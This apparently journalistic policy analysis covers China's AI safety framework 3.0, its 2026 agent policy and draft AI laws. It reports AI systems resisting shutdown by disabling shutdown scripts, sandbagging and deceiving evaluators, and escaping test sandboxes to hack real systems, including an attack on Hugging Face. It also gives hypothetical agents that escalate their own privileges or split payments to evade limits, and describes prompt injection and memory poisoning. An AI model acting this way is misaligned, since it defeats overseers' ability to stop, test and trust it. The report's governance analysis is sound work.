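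The 2025 edition explained more precisely how AI might be misused for weapons. TC260 was worried that extremist groups might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Its countermeasure was still to exclude sensitive material from the training data. This doesn't fully address the risk, because a model that can search the internet or a user's files can retrieve a document that its developer kept out of training. A developer would also have to restrict what the system retrieves and test its answers.

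Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. TC260 feared that flaws in a popular model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed strengthening assessment of how such flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, understandably, since such assessment does nothing about a criminal who has already downloaded a model and retrained it.

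### How Sheehan and Singer read the 2025 edition

Some signs suggest that TC260 wrote the 2025 edition for foreigners, a question that must be settled before the edition can count as evidence of Chinese policy. TC260 published an official English translation and presented the first edition as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. An expert quoted by China Daily said that the 2025 edition brought China closer to international norms.

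Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, and China promoted a different AI initiative at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Version 1.0 had also led to Chinese standards. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework indicates what officials and their technical advisers think and which rules may come next.

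This interpretation is convincing, but it doesn't show how much weight each risk carries. Version 2.0 listed nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the priority in binding rules. They also think China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. Version 3.0 still describes innovation as the first priority.

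Chinese institutions do not all agree about frontier risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker thought AI safety had risen on the government's agenda but leaders hadn't made up their minds about it.

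### What version 3.0 classes as a risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses three classes of risk:

- inherent risks, which come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities;
- application risks, which arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, or when agents and robots go wrong in use;
- derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

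The derivative class of risks dates from the 2025 edition. The English half of version 3.0 labels it "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

The clearest change since 2024 is in the inherent class of risks. Under the heading of behaviour that deviates from expectations, TC260 lists models that break rules to finish a task, obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The first edition described loss of control as a future possibility, but this one treats similar behaviour as a present defect, alongside hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods).

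TC260 supports this with cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to do so. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment. Models also broke out of test environments and hacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description closely matches the attack on Hugging Face in July. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid.

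The discussion of cyberattacks is also much fuller than before. It separates three problems:

- Attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and may be able to build and spread autonomous cyberweapons.
- Defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt.
- An agent with a legitimate task may start an attack on its own because breaking into a system helps it finish.

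TC260 attributes the last problem to weak limits on a model's behaviour, inadequate sandboxes and insufficient live monitoring, combined with permission to use networks, run programs and edit files. It expects serious cases to cause large incidents without warning. A bank that monitors only for attacks by criminals could miss one by its own software. Version 3.0 covers agents in more depth in a separate appendix, which belongs with China's wider policy on agents.

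A risk of losing control can thus appear in all three classes. A model's tendency to deceive testers is an inherent risk, an agent's unrequested attack is an application risk, and a lasting escape from human control is a derivative risk. Dividing the risk this way lets the developer work on the tendency while the company using the agent limits its access, but it also makes it easier for each to assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

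### Open models and the supply chain

Version 3.0 is fairly even-handed about open and closed models. With open models, users can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every downloaded copy. With closed models, the developer alone designs the safeguards. Their rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users can't adapt them to their needs.

Both criticisms are fair, but the one about open models is more serious for frontier risks, because a regulator can require a closed developer to admit auditors, while nobody can recall an open model once would-be attackers have downloaded it.

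According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use them for defensive work. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers to search its systems for flaws without sending confidential files to another company. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast they fix the flaws they find, and a hospital may take months to replace an old system.

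TC260 also tries to regulate the people who download open models. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reposted television interview with Wen, the interviewer notes that version 3.0 lists prohibited acts in downloading and using these models. The list may help companies write rules for their staff, but it will do little to deter criminals, particularly because the framework is voluntary.

The section on supply chains has a more political purpose. Among the safety risks, it lists "individual countries" using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. TC260 doesn't name the United States but almost certainly means it. A sudden loss of supplies could disrupt AI systems that people depend on, but this is a different kind of problem from a model that attacks its surroundings. Its inclusion shows that the framework serves China's industrial policy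 as well as safety.

### The warning about AI that improves itself

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

In "recursive" improvement, each gain helps produce the next. For instance, a model might write more efficient training code, which its developer uses to train a better model that improves the code further. Having people check every change may keep them in control but slow the process down. A company under pressure from competitors has an incentive to check less, and might no longer understand why its newest model behaves as it does.

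The warning matters because a committee under the CAC's guidance put it in the preface of an official document. But the preface assigns no duties, and it leaves open whether loss of control will happen.

Chinese researchers have started to test for related dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for uncontrolled AI research and development, including the "mis-evolution" of agents as they change. It also covers cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, and self-replication. These tests are more specific than anything in the preface, and a developer could use them to decide when to stop a model from working on its successor.

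### From a risk to a grade and a countermeasure

Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks, and Appendix 1 of version 3.0 contains the current grading principles. The grade depends on where people use the AI, how capable and autonomous it is (its "level of intelligence"), and how widely people use it. Safeguards should match the grade. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, counts the grading principles among the most significant changes of 2025.

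Suppose a power company uses an agent to install security updates on the computers that control its network. The agent lacks permission to update one server, so it finds and exploits a flaw in the server to make itself an administrator, then installs the update. No attacker is involved and the agent does what the company wanted, but it breaks into a critical system in the process.

The model's tendency to exceed its permissions is an inherent risk. Its unrequested cyberattack on the server is an application risk of the kind version 3.0 describes. If a model did this repeatedly and people could no longer stop it, that would be a derivative risk.

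The next step is to grade the agent's risk. Its setting suggests a high grade because a mistake could cut off electricity to homes and hospitals. Its level of intelligence also suggests a high grade because it can plan and carry out an attack without help. The scale is moderate if one company uses the agent in one region, and larger if the supplier sells it to forty power companies. An agent that uses the same model to sort a museum's photographs would get a lower grade for its setting, and probably overall.

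The power company then has to choose safeguards that match the high grade. Under the principle of human control at critical stages, an engineer would approve every change of permissions. A circuit breaker could disconnect the agent as soon as it tried to obtain administrator rights. The company should also keep logs that the agent can't alter. The museum may need only a backup of the photographs and an ordinary off switch.

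In cases described in version 3.0, some models disabled their shutdown scripts. An agent with administrator rights may likewise be able to disable a circuit breaker that is a program on the same computer. For "one-click control" to work reliably, the breaker has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as on a separate network device.

The grading factors pose three problems for frontier models. A developer may not know who will use a new model, or for what, so two of the three factors are uncertain until after release. A model used only by the developer's own researchers might get a low score for scale, even though self-improvement would probably begin with such a model. Regulators would have to give a dangerous capability enough weight to outweigh the small number of users. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, could also reduce the score for intelligence.

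Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt it, which is sensible because an energy regulator knows more about power networks than a cybersecurity committee does. Until they do, two companies could grade the same agent differently and both claim to follow the framework.

### Whether Chinese developers follow it

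The framework has no signatories, so there is no list of companies to check. Chinese officials describe a multi-layered system of supervision. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says that it combines company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, identifies serious gaps in testing. Wang says China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Without these tests, some of the most important parts of a company's claim to follow the framework are hard to check.

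Published test results used to include little information about frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. Its test topics included models' appeals for power and hostility to humanity, but the newsletter ChinAI found that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%, which is useful for customers to know but does not help assess the risk of loss of control.

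CAICT overhauled the benchmark on 10 February 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, version 2.0 has a new "frontier safety" dimension that covers deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The new version also tests AI in particular settings, such as energy. These changes make the state-backed test match the risks in the framework much more closely, although its value to outsiders depends on whether CAICT publishes the scores this time.

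The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a fairly low priority also evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The evaluation came before version 3.0 of the framework, but the first version had already included this risk.

On 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently of their developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety related to loss of control was stagnating. The platform also covers Western models, so these trends do not reflect Chinese compliance alone,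 but they suggest that adding loss of control to an official list of principles has not been enough to produce clear progress on it.

Some Chinese developers have nevertheless become more careful. Concordia AI's briefs from September and October 2026 cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance. DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking by agents, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) had already reported on corporate safety commitments in early 2025.

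These measures are consistent with the framework, but the framework may not have caused them. A company may restrict hacking because customers demand it, because the CAC has asked privately or because its own engineers are worried. The incidents at American laboratories in 2026 also gave every developer a reason to recheck its test environments. The best evidence of the framework's influence would be a company changing a release decision because of a grade under Appendix 1, but no such case is publicly known.

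The framework's effect on frontier models therefore depends heavily on what TC260 does next. Its 2026 work plan makes agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports proposals for eight new standards on agents. Concordia AI also says an update to the January 2025 standards plan is a key sign to watch for. If the update includes tests for sandbagging or resistance to shutdown, Chinese developers could for the first time face a formal standard for behaviour that version 3.0 only describes.

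## China's policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued the country's first general policy on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agencies were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Ten of the document's 38 points cover safety and oversight, and the rest mainly cover technology, standards, uses and markets.

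The Opinions impose no fines and do not require agents to be filed with the authorities, although some online summaries claim otherwise. In September the standards committee TC260 added an appendix on agents to its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also voluntary.

### Promotion and control in one document

The Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation from Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The definition doesn't mention language models, so it can cover a cleaning robot as well as software that answers email. It is less clear whether a system needs all five abilities. A program that pays the same rent every month would probably not count because it makes no decisions, but a phone assistant that books taxis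 and remembers nothing afterwards is harder to classify.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives the regulator's reasons for acting. In it, an official blamed agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions for three risks: leaks of private data, unauthorised operations and loss of control over behaviour. The Chinese term for the last is *shikong*, a broad term that TC260 also uses. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026), an English summary for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, translates it as "behavioral malfunction", which sounds much less alarming than "loss of control".

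According to the privacy association IAPP, security research on open-source agent software had already found stolen credentials, leaks of company data and prompt injections that made agents act without authorisation. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, has commented on one such agent, OpenClaw. Concordia AI quotes Liu as saying that a well-built agent should be "an honest risk communicator and reliable solution provider".

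But the government also wants agents in use quickly. The Opinions carry out the State Council's broader policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which aims for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. This target groups agents with devices, so it doesn't show how many agents the government expects. The Opinions set no comparable numerical target for safety.

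China also treats agent companies as strategic assets. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

### The 19 scenarios

Half of the document's points describe where the three agencies want agents to be used. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the full list.

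| Area | Scenarios | One of the proposed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Research exploration; research and development assistance | Running an experiment from design to analysis |
| Industry | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; agriculture; finance | Dispatching electricity |
| Consumption | Devices and apps; culture and tourism; commercial services | Shopping and paying bills |
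| Public welfare | Education; health care; human resources; information services | Drawing up treatment plans |
| Social governance | Government services; courts; public safety; urban governance; tendering and bidding | Reviewing evidence |

Mistakes in several of these scenarios could kill people or deny someone a fair trial. The agencies call for steady and prudent deployment and mostly describe agents in courts and government offices as assistants. But for public tenders, they propose agents that manage the whole process, and they want smarter supervision of bids. If the buyer and the supervisor use agents that run on the same model, both agents could miss the same rigged bid.

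The scenario on information services includes agents for moderating content and for "public opinion guidance", which would make them tools of the state's control over online debate. Such an agent could harm people's freedom to speak even when it works as intended, and none of the document's safety provisions addresses that risk.

*Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, calls the Chinese approach top-down and contrasts it with Singapore's guide for organisations. The description is fair for the scenarios, which the central government chose, but less so for the safety provisions, which leave a good deal to companies and industry associations.

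### Who decides what

Point 6, on decision-making authority, is the most useful of the safety provisions. It separates decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.

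An invented case shows what a company would have to work out. A furniture maker in Foshan has sixty employees and an agent that buys supplies and pays for them from the company's account. The company might divide the decisions like this:

- only the finance manager may approve a new supplier's bank account or change the agent's limits;
- the agent may place an order above 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) once a purchasing clerk authorises it;
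- the agent may compare prices and reorder screws or packaging from approved suppliers without asking, as long as the order stays below that amount.

The company would have to choose these boundaries itself, because the agencies call for clear limits without saying which decisions belong in which class. A competitor could let its agent approve new bank accounts and still claim to have followed point 6. But it is sensible to classify decisions rather than whole agents, because an agent that can safely search a thousand catalogues on its own can still be unsafe managing the list of bank accounts.

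The agent can also easily get round a spending limit on each order by splitting a purchase. If it needs 24,000 yuan of timber by Friday and the clerk is on holiday, it can place three orders of 8,000 yuan. Each order is within its authority, but together they defeat the purpose of the limit. The company therefore also needs a daily spending limit and a rule that related orders count as one.

The user's final say is harder to guarantee when an action can't be reversed. A company's finance manager may learn of an AI agent's bad payment within a minute and still be unable to get the money back. Holding each payment for an hour would give the manager time to cancel it but would slow purchasing. If the agent makes sixty small purchases a day, the manager will probably stop reading the notices, and a clerk who has to authorise forty orders before lunch may approve them all without checking them.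 The Opinions formally protect the user's authority, but the company has to make sure that somebody has time to review the agent's actions.

It also has to decide who "the user" is. The clerk gives the agent its instructions, but the money belongs to the company. If the clerk can authorise anything the agent proposes, a dishonest clerk can use the agent to pay a friend.

### Guardrails, records and suppliers

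Under point 7, developers are to build rules and "behavioral guardrails" into agents. In the furniture maker's case, a 10,000-yuan limit in the bank's payment system would be a much stronger guardrail than an instruction to the model, because a prompt injection might override the instruction.

The agencies also propose exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses. The basic technique is to keep a log in which each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later one. If the bank and the supplier hold copies of the latest fingerprint, neither the furniture maker nor its agent can rewrite the log unnoticed.

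Such a log proves only that nobody has altered an entry since it was written. If the agent falsely records that a clerk approved an order, the log preserves the false entry. The approval should therefore come from the clerk's own login, and the payment record from the bank.

Point 9 covers the supply chain, by which the agencies mean access to models, calls to other companies' software and the extension tools that agents use. The agencies propose setting security standards for an agent's whole life and exploring a system of shared warnings. For example, the furniture maker's agent might use an add-on that reads invoices. If a criminal hides code in an update to swap the account numbers, every customer of the add-on is at risk, and the first company to notice can warn the rest. Small companies would gain most because they rarely have anyone who checks updates.

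The agencies also raise social concerns that have little to do with frontier risk. They want agents to respect mainstream values, and they warn against manipulative pricing and against addiction or emotional dependence among minors and the elderly.

### Which agents would face filing, testing and recall

Oversight is to depend on where people use an agent and how much harm it could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to allow. They can apply measures such as filing (registering a product with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

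The furniture maker's agent looks like office software, so it would probably fall in the lower tier. If a hospital used the same product to buy medicines, the product might first have to go through filing and testing, because a wrong order could leave patients without a drug. A new instruction from the user could move a general-purpose agent from one tier to the other, as it could under the EU's high-risk rules.

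The Opinions also don't specify whether access to a company account is enough to put an agent in the upper tier. Finance is surely a sensitive sector, but the furniture maker isn't a bank. A product that sends payments for 50,000 small companies could do more financial damage than an experimental agent inside one bank, so regulators would do well to consider the total sum an agent can move as well as the sector of the company that uses it.

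Recall works fairly well for agents that run on the seller's servers, since the seller can switch off the faulty version for everyone. But a furniture maker that uses the agent to order timber would immediately need another way to order it. This is a good reason to require a manual fallback before approving an agent for a hospital or a power company.

Oversight of the lower tier depends heavily on outside pressure. The agencies want independent testing services whose results different bodies recognise. They also want voluntary credit ratings for companies, with penalties for misconduct such as false advertising or hiding defects. A bad rating could drive customers away, but because the ratings are voluntary, sellers that expect a bad one have a reason not to take part.

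### Whether filing is already compulsory

The text of the Opinions contains no effective date, no penalty for failing to file an agent, and no office or deadline for filing. It therefore doesn't support the claims in some online summaries that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026 and that companies have had to file their agents since then.

The policy document directs officials to "explore" a registry, "encourage" companies to follow standards and "support" the drafting of mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. The sentence on filing is firmer, but it directs regulators to act in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards, so the power to demand a filing has to come from one of those. In the Q&A that Geopolitechs translates, the CAC official said the supporting policies still had to be improved.

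The mistake may come from confusing the agent policy with China's regulation on AI companions. Concordia AI reported that China completed this regulation, which bans virtual partners for minors, around the same time. IAPP discussed the agent policy and the rules on human-like AI together, so readers could easily apply a date or filing duty from one to the other.

The standards that might give the policy force were also at an early stage. The eight new agent standards that Concordia AI described were proposals in a report that also set out 11 threats from agents. TC260's framework of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't give the policy force either.

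A company that sells agents in China still has duties under the country's binding laws and would be foolish to ignore the Opinions. Geopolitechs expects the cost of entering the market to depend increasingly on how risky an agent's use is, with finance, medicine and government among the most expensive. A developer of medical agents faces no fine today for breaching point 11, but it should start keeping test records now because the health regulator may ask for them later.

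### A registry and a common protocol

The agencies' larger goal is an "intelligent internet", where agents deal directly with one another. Agents would need a way to find each other, prove who they are and exchange messages.

The first part is a registration platform, which officials are to explore. It would give each agent a digital identity and let others search for agents and look up their declared capabilities, developer, deployment, supported protocols and certificates. The furniture maker's agent could use it to find a timber merchant's sales agent that offers oak, and check that it has a valid certificate before asking for a price.

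The registry would mainly be a directory for other agents and their users, whereas filing would inform a regulator about a product. This difference could shrink in practice. If large shopping platforms refused to deal with unregistered agents, registration would become unavoidable even without a law requiring it, and the registry's operator would learn a great deal about who uses agents in China. American work on agent identity starts instead from existing login and permission standards.

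The second part is the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). Such protocols set common formats so that agents from different companies can exchange requests and results. The agencies mention AIP only once, when they call for companies to make wider use of national and industry standards on it, and give no technical details. They also recommend IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, for direct connections between agents. IPv6 has enough addresses for every agent to have its own, though an address shows only where a message came from, not who is responsible for it.

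Even when two agents can find and understand each other, the timber merchant needs to know that the buyer's agent is authorised to spend 8,000 yuan, and both companies need a procedure for handling a wrong delivery. The Opinions list payments and conflict resolution among the technologies that still need research. Registration also doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave, because the agent's developer writes the declaration of its abilities, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model.

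Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems for agents could split the internet. A furniture maker that exports to Ohio would then need two purchasing agents, one for each system, or a translator between the systems, which attackers could also target.

### Appendix 2 of the safety framework

TC260's framework, by contrast, focuses on what can go wrong with agents. Its Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", is longer than the other two appendices combined. In the main text, TC260 sorts the security risks of agents into four groups, which apply to the furniture maker as follows.

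| Risk | What TC260 includes | How it could happen at the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authority | A thief uses the agent's key to order goods to another address |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, drift from the task, hijacked goals | Told to cut costs, the agent buys wood too weak for chairs |
| Use of tools | Hijacked or poisoned tools, false replies from tools, overload | The invoice reader returns the wrong account number |
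| Memory | Poor retention, distortion, contamination, theft | A forged email leads the agent to store a thief's bank details as the supplier's |

The last row matters most for the three classes of decision. Only the finance manager may approve a new bank account. But if the agent's memory already lists the thief's account as the supplier's normal one, the next payment looks like a routine reorder, which the agent may make alone. The agent then makes a decision reserved for a person, even though nobody has changed the rules. The approved accounts should therefore be kept in a separate list that the agent can read but not edit.

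The framework's general principles set out the order of the work, which starts with risk analysis. The furniture maker would list every account, tool and memory store that the agent can reach, and go through the four groups for each. It may well discover that the agent can read the staff's salaries, because someone gave the agent access to a whole folder when it needed only one file.

The next step is to grade the risk by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Buying screws is a low-stakes task, but the agent plans and pays without help, which raises the grade. The scale depends on whose risk is being graded, since the furniture maker has one company's account at risk, while the agent's seller has possibly thousands, all exposed to the same flaw.

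The company then matches its safeguards to the grade. It could give the agent its own identity instead of letting it use the clerk's password, remove its access to the salary folder, set the limits at the bank, and require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details. The company could skip most of these safeguards for an agent that only compares prices.

Finally, TC260 expects continuous adjustment as risks change. When the seller replaces the model behind the agent, the old test results are weak evidence about the new version, so the company should repeat the important tests before letting it make payments. CNR reports that companies are to build safety into every stage up to a product's withdrawal. When the furniture maker stops using the agent, that means deleting its memory and cancelling its keys, since a thief could use a working key to get into the company account.

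Responsibility for these steps is spread across several parties, and TC260 gives separate guidance for model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them, and users. In a company with sixty employees, the same person may be both operator and user, and will depend on the seller for most of the technical information.

### How seriously the policy takes loss of control

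Geopolitechs observes that, unlike many American discussions of AI safety, the Opinions don't centre on catastrophic risk. They list loss of operational control alongside other technical problems such as data poisoning and privacy leaks, and call for measures against automated attacks. They don't mention agents that deceive evaluators or help people make weapons.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts dispute the worst-case scenarios for AI agents because they think these assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that, in practice, people can limit an agent's computing power, cap its credit, restrict its access and shut it down.

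That argument is largely right for the furniture maker's agent, which can't spend money that the bank refuses to release. But the argument assumes that the agent can't get around the limits, for example by hacking the computer that stores its credit cap. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, two months after the Opinions appeared, showed that this assumption may be wrong.

By September, the official language had become more urgent. In the fifth principle of version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 names loss of control over agents' behaviour as a prominent risk. The framework doesn't contradict the Opinions, since it is a catalogue of risks and they are an industrial policy with safety provisions. But the CAC helped to issue the Opinions and guided the framework, and it will have a large say in what any compulsory test of agents contains. A test drawn only from the Opinions could check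 whether a purchasing agent respects its spending limit without checking whether the agent can remove that limit.

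## China's proposed AI law and the binding rules already in force

China has no general AI law, although in 2023 the government planned to submit a draft to the legislature that year. Its agent policy and TC260's safety framework are voluntary, so the binding rules for frontier models come from narrower measures. The most important of these lets the internet regulator, the CAC, check chatbots before the public can use them. This measure focuses on the content models generate and does much less about models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape a test environment. Several groups of legal scholars have drafted general laws that would go further.

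### From the 2023 plan to the November statement

The State Council, China's cabinet, intended to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in 2023, according to Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023). No draft appeared. The State Council listed the law again in its 2024 legislative plan but left it out of the 2025 plan, which on AI mentioned only legislative work for its "healthy development".

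This is partly because China already had a quicker method. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as a series of rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems, beginning with recommendation algorithms. The method suits harms that are already visible, such as a shopping app charging loyal customers more, but it is poorly suited to frontier risks because the first concrete problem may be a catastrophe.

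Scholars also disagreed about what a general law should contain. A Beihang University journal brought members of the two main drafting teams together in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors wrote that most academics now wanted faster legislation, but that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. Some of that dispute continues. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps". *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, objects that people who call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation ignore differences in what AI systems can do and where they are used.

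Political interest in a general AI law nevertheless recovered. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that several deputies proposed one at the legislature's 2025 session, and that the legislature's website republished a front-page article about their proposals. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for better AI laws and regulations, according to Cao's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026). The technology site ITHome reported that on 31 July 2026 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said work on the AI law would speed up.

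On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the agency's innovation department, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. According to National Business Daily, Wang also announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision. The government will push developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities.

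The promise on incidents is the most relevant to frontier risk. According to Sina Finance, Wang said at the same briefing that several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with one. But the planning agency doesn't pass laws, and Wang gave no date for a draft. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI statute.

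### The scholars behind the drafts

Legal scholars in China often draft a complete law before the government publishes its own. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released its Model Law in August 2023 and version 1.1 the following month, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). The team published version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. A rival team led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law circulated a draft in March 2024. One member of that team worked at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

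The CASS project has government funding, and MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that government advisers on AI legislation took part. This doesn't guarantee influence. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on the first version notes that CASS scholars also drafted a privacy law at a government office's request. They finished it in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. AI changes faster than privacy did, so a draft from 2023 could go out of date sooner.

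### A permit or a registration

The two teams chose different ways to control the riskiest AI. Under the Model Law, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), a national AI office would write a "negative list" of products and services that nobody could develop or offer without a permit. For AI outside the list, a provider would only have to file basic information and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch.

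A company applying for a permit would need specialists in safety and human supervision, secure technical controls, and emergency plans suited to the risk. Officials would check the application within ten working days and then have 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. The company would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the product's risks, so one that improves its model every month could spend most of the year waiting.

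The Model Law's great strength is that it requires the permit before research and development, so it would cover a dangerous model that never leaves the company, such as the models that attacked Hugging Face. However, it doesn't specify which capabilities belong on the list. It tells officials to consider AI's economic importance and the harm that could follow if somebody attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained a system. The harm criterion treats the system as a target or a stolen tool, so it doesn't fit well with a model that attacks another company on its own initiative, although officials could probably list such a model anyway because of its importance.

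The draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a category called "critical AI". It covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models that others can build on) above certain thresholds for computing power, parameters and use. The draft does not set these thresholds. Officials would identify critical AI and notify its provider, who would have seven working days to register. The draft requires a licence only where another law does.

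| | CASS Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Zhang and colleagues' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules apply to | Products and services on the negative list | Critical AI, including very large foundation models |
| Before development | Permit | Nothing specific |
| Before release | Permit; safety tests | Risk assessment |
| Duties for foundation models | Risk management; a supervisory body with mostly outside members; annual public report | If critical: a security department, yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan |
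| Human control | For listed AI, people must be able to take over at any time | For critical AI, users must be able to supervise it effectively |
| General AI | No separate clause | Alignment, regular safety assessments and reports to the regulator |
| Open-source AI | No exemption | Exempt if free |
| Maximum fine for serious breaches | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |

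### Assessments, emergencies and "general AI"

Both drafts require companies to assess safety, but neither requires them to test for the main frontier risks. Zhang and colleagues list four topics for the assessment before release: bias, effects on the public and on individuals, ethics review, and whether the safeguards match the risk. A conscientious developer could assess whether its model helps people make biological weapons under the second topic, but a less careful one could write only about discrimination.

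The emergency provisions are more concrete. Under the Model Law, a developer that finds an unsolved problem from the research stage must suspend or withdraw the product. Zhang and colleagues would let developers of critical AI interrupt its operation when necessary and would require them to report incidents. Officials would run emergency drills and random inspections, and could order outside audits. A drill might reveal, for example, that the only engineer who knows how to cut off a model's internet access is unavailable.

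Article 77 of the 2024 draft comes closest to addressing loss of control. It requires developers of "general AI" to use value alignment, which means training a model to act in line with human values, to assess safety regularly in light of the system's capabilities, and to send the results to the regulator. The draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can use in several fields, so the clause covers every current frontier model. The Chinese term can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level abilities in all areas.

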